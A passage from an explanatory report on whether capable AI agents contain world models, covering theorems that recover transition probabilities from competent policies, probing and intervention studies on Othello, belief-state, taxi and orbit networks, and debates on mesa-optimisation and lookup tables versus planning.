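An agent can perform moderately well without knowing anything by choosing at random. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first move, its failure rate is at most 0.5 whatever the value of k, but its choices reveal nothing about the corridor. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5, and finds the value of k at which the agent's more probable first move changes. The result is less precise than for a deterministic agent. With δ = 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.046 with 250, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for the deterministic agent.

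Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that a deterministic agent has to handle. In the original proof, the goal for 25 attempts has to list every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Goals that join only two sequences, like the unbroken runs in the experiment, are enough. For a fixed failure rate below 0.5, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n ÷ n, which is faster than 1/√n.

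The result for hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because it holds even in a building where every place looks the same to the robot. Only the robot's first move requires knowledge. After that, wandering at random is optimal, because the robot has unlimited time and will eventually make every attempt the goal requires. Each attempt succeeds with the usual probability whether or not the robot notices.

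Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, the best policies wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover the probabilities from them. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if success counted for less the longer it took.

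### Bets about future observations

Nayebi handles hidden states with bets about what the agent will observe. The agent first reports whether it expects a particular event, and the environment then runs through a fixed sequence of actions. The agent wins if its report was right. The report does not affect the environment.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. An agent that bets against it wins with probability 0.2, so its regret is 0.75. If the event's probability is 0.55, betting against it produces a regret of only 0.18. In general, an agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has a regret of

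w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

where m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, but it can bet either way when the odds are close to even.

Nayebi assumes a limit only on average regret, so the results also cover agents that randomise and agents that fail badly at some tasks, but the conclusion is weaker. In fully observed environments, Nayebi bounds the average error in the recovered transition probabilities, but this bound never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are. An agent that chooses perfectly for nine-tenths of the transitions and knows nothing about the rest would still have an average regret of at most 0.1.

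Bets also show when an agent needs memory. In the corridor without painted numbers, consider a bet that the robot will see the goal at least once if it moves west twice. At the start, when the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three empty cells, the probability of winning is about 0.37. After the robot has moved east twice without seeing the goal, the probability is about 0.75, because the robot is probably in cell 4.

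In both situations, the robot's latest observation is an empty cell. Without memory, it must bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 0.21. If its average regret is lower, its memory must distinguish the two histories. Nayebi's theorem generalises this to any pair of histories for which opposite bets are better by a clear margin, provided such pairs come up often enough in the evaluation. Nayebi's results on modularity, changing conditions and similarity between agents are also based on this theorem.

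The theorem specifies which histories the memory must distinguish, but not how. Either a belief state or a step counter distinguishes the two histories in the corridor.

An agent's bets may not reveal the probabilities, even if it bets perfectly. The best bet is the same whether an event has probability 0.6 or 0.75. Nayebi constructs two environments in which some of the probabilities differ but the best bet on every test is the same, so nobody could tell from an optimal agent's bets which environment it was in.

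Nayebi's solution is similar to varying the trader's costs. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on to 95%. If the robot has just under a 75% chance of seeing the goal, it should prefer betting on the event to entering any of the seven lotteries with chances up to 65%. Seven of the ten lotteries gives an estimate of 0.7. More lotteries give a finer estimate.

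With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, 0.15 for an average regret of 0.01, and 0.45 for an average regret of 0.1. The last bound is weak, since always guessing one half would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

This method recovers predictions for one test at a time. To recover a compact rule that updates the predictions after each action and observation, Nayebi makes further assumptions, including that the rule is linear.

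### What would have happened otherwise

A transition function doesn't answer every causal question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to go with what, what will happen if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Transition probabilities answer questions at the second level, as long as choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. According to Nayebi, the theorem by Richens and Everitt also reaches the second level. Counterfactual questions, at the third level, can remain unanswered even if an agent is optimal at all the goals and we recover every transition probability exactly.

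Nayebi proves this with a pair of models, which we can picture as two machines. Each has two buttons and a lamp, and tosses a hidden fair coin whenever someone presses a button. On machine A, the coin alone decides whether the lamp lights. On machine B, the second button reverses the coin's effect.

| Hidden coin | Machine A, either button | Machine B, first button | Machine B, second button |
|---|---|---|---|
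| Heads | On | On | Off |
| Tails | Off | Off | On |

On both machines, each button turns the lamp on half the time. Suppose you press the first button and the lamp comes on, so the coin must have landed heads. If you had pressed the second button instead, the lamp would still have come on with machine A, but not with machine B. You could press the buttons for years without finding out which machine you have, because both produce the same frequencies.

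An agent can answer the counterfactual question only if it knows how the hidden coin combines with the buttons. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, the agent needs only the transition function, because that function then determines what each action would have done.

### Encoding a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows its environment in any deeper sense. We can build a robot that passes the test without predicting anything, so a policy can encode a model that the agent never uses.

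In the corridor with numbered cells and ten attempts per goal, there are 32 combinations of a starting cell, a move and a resulting cell, and ten values of k from 0 to 9. We can therefore give the robot a table with 320 entries, each listing east or west as its first move. After that move, the robot wanders at random. Cifuentes's proof shows that this policy is optimal for these goals. We could recover the transition probabilities from the table to within the theorem's margin of error, but the robot uses the table only to look up its first move.

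Filling in the table still required information about how the corridor works. This part of the theorem's conclusion holds whether a policy comes from an engineer, from training or from evolution. The process that produced the policy must have had access to enough information to estimate the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent cannot be reliably competent at long tasks in a domain whose workings are too hard to learn.

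The table works because the proof uses only a small set of goals, whereas the theorem is stated for agents that can handle every composite goal up to depth n. The corridor has 768 possible sub-goals and about 450 million sequences of three. Any set of these sequences makes a composite goal, although many of the sets are equivalent. No robot could store a separate answer for every composite goal, so it would need a compact way to work the answers out. A world model and a planner would do this, and it is hard to think of a better candidate. But this argument depends on how much a robot can store and compute, which the theorem doesn't consider.

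The result also depends heavily on the range of goals at which the agent is assumed to be competent. The goals in the proof are close to direct questions about whether a probability is above or below some value, so it isn't surprising that the right answers reveal it. The guarantee is weak for shallower goals. At a depth of five, which allows only two attempts, the error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 can be as large as 0.37 when δ = 0.1.

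An agent with a single goal reveals still less about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find that a policy that is optimal for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. This is the information we gain by learning which of mⁿ equally likely policies is optimal. The result holds for any reward that isn't constant, whether the agent maximises a discounted total, a total over a limited time or a long-run average.

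For 20 states and 5 actions, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, the policy contains about 46 bits. The transition function consists of 100 probability distributions, one for each action in each state, so the policy contains less than half a bit per distribution. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore contain very little information about how its world works.

An agent that must achieve several goals, but not every possible goal, may need only part of a world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues, 2026) studies how large language models can serve as partial world models using affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible, to make an agent's search for good actions more efficient.

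Richens and colleagues suggest their theorem could also help explain the evolution of intelligence. If a failed attempt can be fatal, an animal has to get simple either-or navigation choices right the first time. They argue that it would then need a world model, which could go on to support causal reasoning and social understanding without any special pressure such as a complicated social life. This argument seems too quick, because few animals face choices that depend on whether an action will work more than 200 times out of 250, and at shallow depths the theorem requires only a rough model. Natural selection could also have given animals good stored responses to common situations, like those in the robot's table. Even a complete transition model wouldn't settle counterfactual questions, so some kinds of causal reasoning would require more.

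They also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this removes a major reason for avoiding explicit models. If they are right about the breadth of competence that generality involves, a model-free method can succeed only by producing a policy that encodes a model. Designers may still prefer such a method if it needs less data or computation. The theorem compares what different policies must contain, not how efficiently different training methods produce them.

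## What models of the world have been found inside trained networks?

With the theorems about competence, researchers can infer a world model from an agent's choices, but a robot that only looks up its first move in a table can pass the same test. Researchers can also look inside an artificial neural network by recording its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, and by changing them while the network runs. In most of these experiments, they train transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next item in a sequence.

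### Probes, interventions and controls

Suppose a network predicts the next move of a robot that wanders along a corridor of cells, where moves never fail and the robot never walks into an end wall. To check whether the network keeps track of the robot's cell, we run the network on thousands of journeys and record its activations and the true cell at each step. We then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the cell from the activations. If the probe is accurate on new journeys, the activations contain information about the cell.

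Recovering the cell from the network's activations with a probe proves little by itself. The network receives the list of moves, which determines the cell, so the activations are bound to contain some trace of it, and a powerful probe could count the moves itself. Researchers therefore often use linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. They also train the same probe on a network with random weights, and credit the trained network only with the improvement over that baseline.

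The network may also contain the information without using it. To test this, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output switches from cell 2 to cell 1, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses this information, it should stop predicting moves to the west. Since any disturbance might alter the prediction, researchers also make an equally large change in a random direction as a control.

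### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary labels, and the network received neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

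They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with one hidden layer did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect.

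| Probe | Error in the best layer, trained network | Error in the best layer, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| One hidden layer: black, white or empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 0.4% | 63% |

The network represented the board linearly, but the first linear probes were trained to detect the wrong property. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation.

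Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that a single disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 moves were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network can't have memorised the right moves. Those boards averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

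Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one vector to the activations in each layer. In both experiments, the researchers edited several layers because later layers can otherwise restore the original board. Li and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper on defining world models that a single layer may be enough to read a world model, but controlling it may require editing several.

### One board or many rules of thumb?

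The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network's predictions of legal moves are sometimes correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the full board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changes the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably combines several methods.

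In a 2024 post, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics". They found, for example, a neuron that activates after a particular kind of capture and updates the record of the captured discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes many neurons with simple rules about the board. A network that works this way can still represent the board accurately, because many narrow rules can together keep the representation up to date. But it would have only a patchwork of rules for how the board changes.

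Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart three violations: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and playing out of turn. Ranking moves by how much the activations changed from the previous move, which requires no labelled examples, placed a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information. Recognising an illegal move is also easier than predicting the board that follows a legal one.

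Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout and that their features were very similar. Adam Karvonen extended the approach to chess in 2024 and found that he could again read the board with linear probes.

### Belief states in a triangle

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. When observations instead leave the state uncertain, the best predictions require a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states.

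One of their examples is a process that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who starts watching at a random point can update the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the coin toss | Chance of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
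| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, an observer who saw "0, 1" now knows that another 0 will follow, while one who saw "1, 0" knows that a 1 will follow. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose this difference and predict the digit after that less accurately.

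The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. This process has only seven possible beliefs.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, for which an observer's beliefs form a more complicated pattern. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The process then prints a letter, A, B or C, which matches the new state with probability 0.85. After "A, A", an observer should be about 97% sure of the first state. After "A, B", the probabilities of the three states are about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Each letter maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle closer to one corner. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

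Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letters alone and fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The result closely matched the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the letter sequences and refitted the map, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the map couldn't have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

In another process, two random binary digits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers.

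Shai and colleagues studied the network's belief states, but did not test how it updates them or intervene to see whether it uses them. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

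*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why predicting legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the grid, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

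"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks that the network recognises continuations that are possible after only one of them.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

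| Training routes | Valid next turns | Position read by a linear probe | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes when they replaced 10% of its turns, but only 51% of its routes were valid when they replaced 75%.

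Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors to routes from the true map at the network's error rate, the reconstruction was much more accurate, so occasional errors alone didn't explain the result.

The training data mattered in Othello too. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Large language models of the time had similar problems with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

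### A good map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. In 200 test cases, the network chose the correct final turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

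They also tested whether the network represents dynamics by inserting the representation of an intersection, supplying a move, and checking which intersection's representation grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the correct next intersection. This is evidence of a world model in the full sense, because the network represents where each move leads as well as where the taxi is.

Beckmann and colleagues trace many of the failures to how the network stores its map. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When a long journey is still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the network can confuse that position with another. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so most confusions still lead to a legal turn.

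Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the proportion of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Poor localisation therefore explains part of the problem, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

Their defence doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest routes, where they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections and a probe recovered only 23.5% of the streets. Architecture also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task, while wider ones hardly improved.

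### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explained those orbits and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns such general laws.

A transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun made almost perfect predictions for new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

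They repeated the exercise with many solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and none was Newton's law. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison is somewhat generous, because a planet's own mass has very little effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from positions alone. This may explain some of the strange formulas, but probably not the poor results within a single solar system.

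The same paper tests Othello networks by giving each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training the network on a few examples. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 on this measure after learning Othello and 0.708 without that training. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different boards.

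This is compatible with the successful probes. A probe trained on many examples can find a board that is present in the activations, but a network learning a new task from a few examples may rely on other features. Vafa and colleagues found that these networks tend to group boards that have the same legal moves. When they trained one network to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one.

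### What prediction rewards

Training on prediction penalises a network for confusing two states only when the confusion makes its predictions worse on the training data. In a corridor with five cells, a robot can move either way from each of the three middle cells. A network that treats these three as one cell predicts the legal moves correctly until the robot reaches an end. It has to tell them apart to predict perfectly over long journeys, which is why Shai and colleagues expect belief states in the best predictors. But if the difference rarely affects its predictions, a network can do nearly as well without learning to distinguish the cells.

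This explains why the variety of the training data matters. A taxi that always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so training on its routes does little to teach a network what lies off them. Random walks reach the same intersections from many directions and with many destinations. The theorems about competence have a similar limit, since they guarantee an accurate model only when the agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals.

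The orbit network is an extreme case. Orbital positions follow smooth, regular curves, so the network can predict them without representing force. Changing the architecture can change this result. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used a modified architecture to recover Newton's law from orbital data.

Most of these networks are small, and all of them learned by predicting sequences in simple worlds. An agent that learns by trial and error faces different pressures because its own mistakes take it into unfamiliar states. The best-known such agent, the game-playing program AlphaZero, is hard to compare with the Othello network because AlphaZero's designers built in the board and the rules. In a 2026 study cited by Beckmann and colleagues, Michael Lepori and colleagues found that larger language models can form representations from the text they are given and still fail to use them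 when a task requires it.

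## Why would selection favour planning over stored responses?

An agent that represents its world accurately may still choose its actions without planning. For any planner that runs for a limited time, we could list what it does after every possible sequence of observations, then build a second agent that only looks up its actions in that list. The two agents behave identically, so if selection favours the planner, it must be because storing and running them takes different amounts of resources, or because the list leaves out some situations.

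### The size of a lookup table

If there are k possible observations, there are kᵗ different sequences of length t, and the lookup table needs a row for each. A table that covers every length up to T has k + k² + … + kᵀ rows.

| Time steps | Rows with 2 possible observations | Rows with 10 possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

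By comparison, the corridor robot that updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule runs the same short program at step 100 as at step 1.

Altair uses this difference in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* to exclude lookup tables. Suppose we run every policy in a diverse class of environments for T steps, and keep only those with regret of at most ε and a description of at most L bits. Altair hopes that the remaining policies have more and more agent structure as T grows and as ε and L shrink. Ideally, someone could calculate the least agent structure a model could have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. The measure of agent structure would be zero for a lookup table and highest for an ideal agent.

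If L is too small, no policy performs well, because a ten-line program can do only so much. L must therefore be at least as large as the description of some real agent. Raising the required score indefinitely would also rule out every policy, since only finitely many action sequences fit into T steps, so Altair measures the shortfall from ideal performance.

This is still not a theorem or a precise conjecture. The result might depend on the order in which T, ε and L approach their limits. Altair also accepts that some policies may reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure.

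Limiting the description length also doesn't guarantee that the remaining policies plan. In mazes without loops, for example, always following the left wall works, and that rule is shorter than almost any planner. The environments therefore have to be varied enough that short heuristics fail as well as long lists of stored responses. Altair also suggests selecting for robustness. For any finite lookup table, there may be a larger class of environments that the table has no rows for, but that an agent that plans may still cope with.

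### When training would produce a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines when training would produce a system that searches for good actions itself. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimiser. It searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents.

Their argument starts from a simple model. Finding a good policy means narrowing down a huge set of candidates, and each halving of the set counts as one bit of optimisation. Training can supply P bits in total. The environment comes in N varieties, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning a response to each variety, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the system runs. Each variety then receives

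(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Tuning must be shared among all N varieties, but the search works on whichever one the system faces. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build.

| Varieties of environment | Bits per variety, all spent on tuning | Bits per variety, all spent on search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 20 |

With these numbers, search does better than stored responses once there are more than 50 varieties. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes questionable simplifications. Real environments usually have a lot in common, so a response tuned to one will often help in others. Training may also never reach a good search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and the partly built versions may perform badly.

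Their other argument is about compression and applies even to a single environment. Suppose a network must output a path through one very long maze. Listing 10,000 left or right turns takes up to 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze fits in a few hundred characters. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver after seeing only one maze. But if the maze has no loops, a rule to follow the left wall is even shorter, so pressure for compression favours general rules but not necessarily search.

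Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely if the network can store intermediate results, and if the task involves people, since predicting someone who plans may require machinery that can also plan. They expect a penalty on running time to make search less likely, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance during training. A model that learns the output for each input separately cannot be a mesa-optimiser. Evolution has an added pressure for compact methods because a limited amount of DNA has to specify the whole brain, a bottleneck that ordinary training avoids by setting each of a network's weights directly.

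Thane Ruthenis, in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, asks what would make the earlier step of modelling the world worthwhile. He imagines an agent whose memory pairs good actions with as wide a range of situations as possible. The agent handles a new situation by finding similar ones and adapting their actions, which works if a stored situation is close enough. If most new situations are too far from anything in memory, the agent has to work out what state the world is in and derive an action from that.

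The number of examples an agent needs if it relies on stored responses can grow very fast as situations vary in more ways. Suppose situations differ along several independent scales from 0 to 1, and a stored action works only if, on every scale, the new situation is within 0.1 of the one the action was stored for. Covering every situation then takes 25 examples with two scales, almost 10 million with ten, and about 95 trillion with twenty.

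An agent needs far fewer examples if its measure of similarity ignores irrelevant differences. Shuffling all the distant galaxies, for instance, would change the universe enormously but would hardly change what anyone on Earth should do. However, recognising which differences matter already requires some knowledge of how the world works. Ruthenis concludes that such environments favour world models, but not that they favour goal-driven search, since an agent might calculate the right action directly from the state of the world.

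### One search for many goals

In August 2022, Wentworth gave further reasons to expect search to arise. By search, he means a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan. The process accepts a broad range of goals, so it can plan for a new one without being rebuilt. He calls this property retargetability.

Retargetable search is useful even to an agent with only one final goal, because planning tends to break a problem into smaller problems. A robot that has to deliver a parcel to the seventh floor must first find a way to the lift, and then a way from the lift to the right office. These are separate route-finding problems, each with its own start and end. The robot can use a retargetable route finder for both, but if its search works for only one destination, it needs extra machinery for the other.

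Good searches also need heuristics to avoid considering hopeless plans, and Wentworth argues that these depend mostly on the environment, so many goals can share them. If the robot ignores the walls, the shortest route to any office is a straight line, so it can use straight-line distance to decide which corridors to explore first, wherever it is going. Ignoring some of a problem's constraints is a general method for producing heuristics. One search and a set of shared heuristics may then take less space than a separate procedure for each goal, and Wentworth expects both evolution and training to favour compact methods.

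### The cost of running a search

A short program can take a very long time to run. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts a network that performs a fixed amount of computation. In Vendrov's description, the network might perform 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation it uses for search is unavailable for a better stored policy. Vendrov argues that gradient descent puts little or no pressure on networks to have a short description, so the brevity of search does not make up for this loss. Programmers may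 overestimate how natural search is because they write programs to be short and easy to read.

One commenter objected that gradient descent does favour short descriptions indirectly, because simple behaviours can arise from many different settings of the weights, so a search that starts from random weights is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered that this needs further assumptions. For example, if a model is just a large grid of numbers, the shortest description of what it does is usually a list of all those numbers. Neither side had direct evidence about what happens in realistic training.

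Vendrov also makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. Networks may learn to search there because no shortcut would take less computation. The argument also doesn't exclude goal-directed processes that work without search. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with the desired one but doesn't consider several actions and pick the best.

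Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov used it to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Wentworth regarded this as just brute force, and pointed out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov replied that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which in his terms is not very search-like. He considered methods such as Gauss–Jordan elimination the least search-like, as it solves linear equations by direct calculation and never considers a wrong answer. Another commenter worried that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables, and Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

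This report's use of "planning" falls between the two definitions. An agent that works out what a single promising action would lead to, and then rejects that action, has planned without evaluating many candidates. Vendrov's argument about the amount of computation needed applies much more strongly to exhaustive search than to this kind of planning, so it gives little reason to think that a trained network would never look ahead.

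*Searching for Search* (2022) adds two difficulties specific to transformers. Within a single prediction, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, which strictly limits how many steps can happen in sequence. Layers also don't share weights, so a network that needs to evaluate positions at several points in a search has to learn the evaluation separately for each point. But a network could search over something other than complete solutions. A chess player, for example, may look for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. Researchers who look inside a network only for candidate moves would miss this kind of search.

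### Language models as lookup tables

A literal lookup table for a language model would be far too large to exist. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) proposes a compressed version, in which a model contains an enormous collection of small procedures, or circuits. In this account, each circuit takes only a few steps and can use another's output as input. The circuits overlap in the network's activations, so the network can hold many more circuits than it has neurons. Some fast, highly parallel process selects which circuits to use.

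The proposal tries to explain why language models were so capable by early 2026 even though, in the author's view, they didn't behave like relentless optimisers. A model that fails at a problem often seems to try another standard strategy instead of using the details of the failure to work out a new one. This is an impression from watching models work, not a measurement, so the author is tentative, giving 55% to "LLMs are agents" and 45% to "LLMs are stochastic parrots".

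Commenters accepted much of the description but doubted the conclusions drawn from it. People also rely on shallow heuristics for most of what they do. A model that reasons in writing can chain together as many steps as it has room for, and the author admitted not having worked out how this affects the argument. The author had suggested that each written token passes on only about ten bits, but a commenter pointed out that a transformer's later steps can also read the internal states of earlier ones. The strongest objection was that small circuits can in principle combine into almost any program, as logic gates do in a computer, so a model made entirely of shallow circuits could still plan.

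Cunningham (2026), in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, proposes a theory of performance rather than mechanism, in which a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore play standard chess far better than chess with slightly altered rules. Long tasks should be harder because they have more parts, any of which may be unfamiliar. If each part independently has a 5% chance of being unfamiliar, a 5-part task has a 77% chance of containing no unfamiliar parts, but a 20-part task has only a 36% chance.

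Cunningham concedes that recent models can succeed at a rare task by breaking it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. Deciding how to break up a new task, and in what order to do the parts, is much of what Wentworth means by search, so the theory depends on there being a limit to how well models can do this. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM reductionism*, had already objected that calling language models lookup tables suggests they only memorise, when there was evidence that they can learn general algorithms. Deciding between these descriptions requires evidence from inside the networks.

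### When the food moves

There are useful compromises between storing actions and planning. Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze. Each side leads through two rooms to a dead end with food, 10 units on the left and 4 on the right. The agent multiplies the value of food by 0.9 for each step needed to reach it, so the first room on the left is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the first room on the right is worth about 3.2.

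An agent with cached values stores only these totals. It learns them from experience and goes to the room with the higher total. This takes hardly any computation, but the totals don't record where the food is or how to reach it.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced, stores predictions of where the agent will go. As Russek and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain, each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ if the agent starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

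V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

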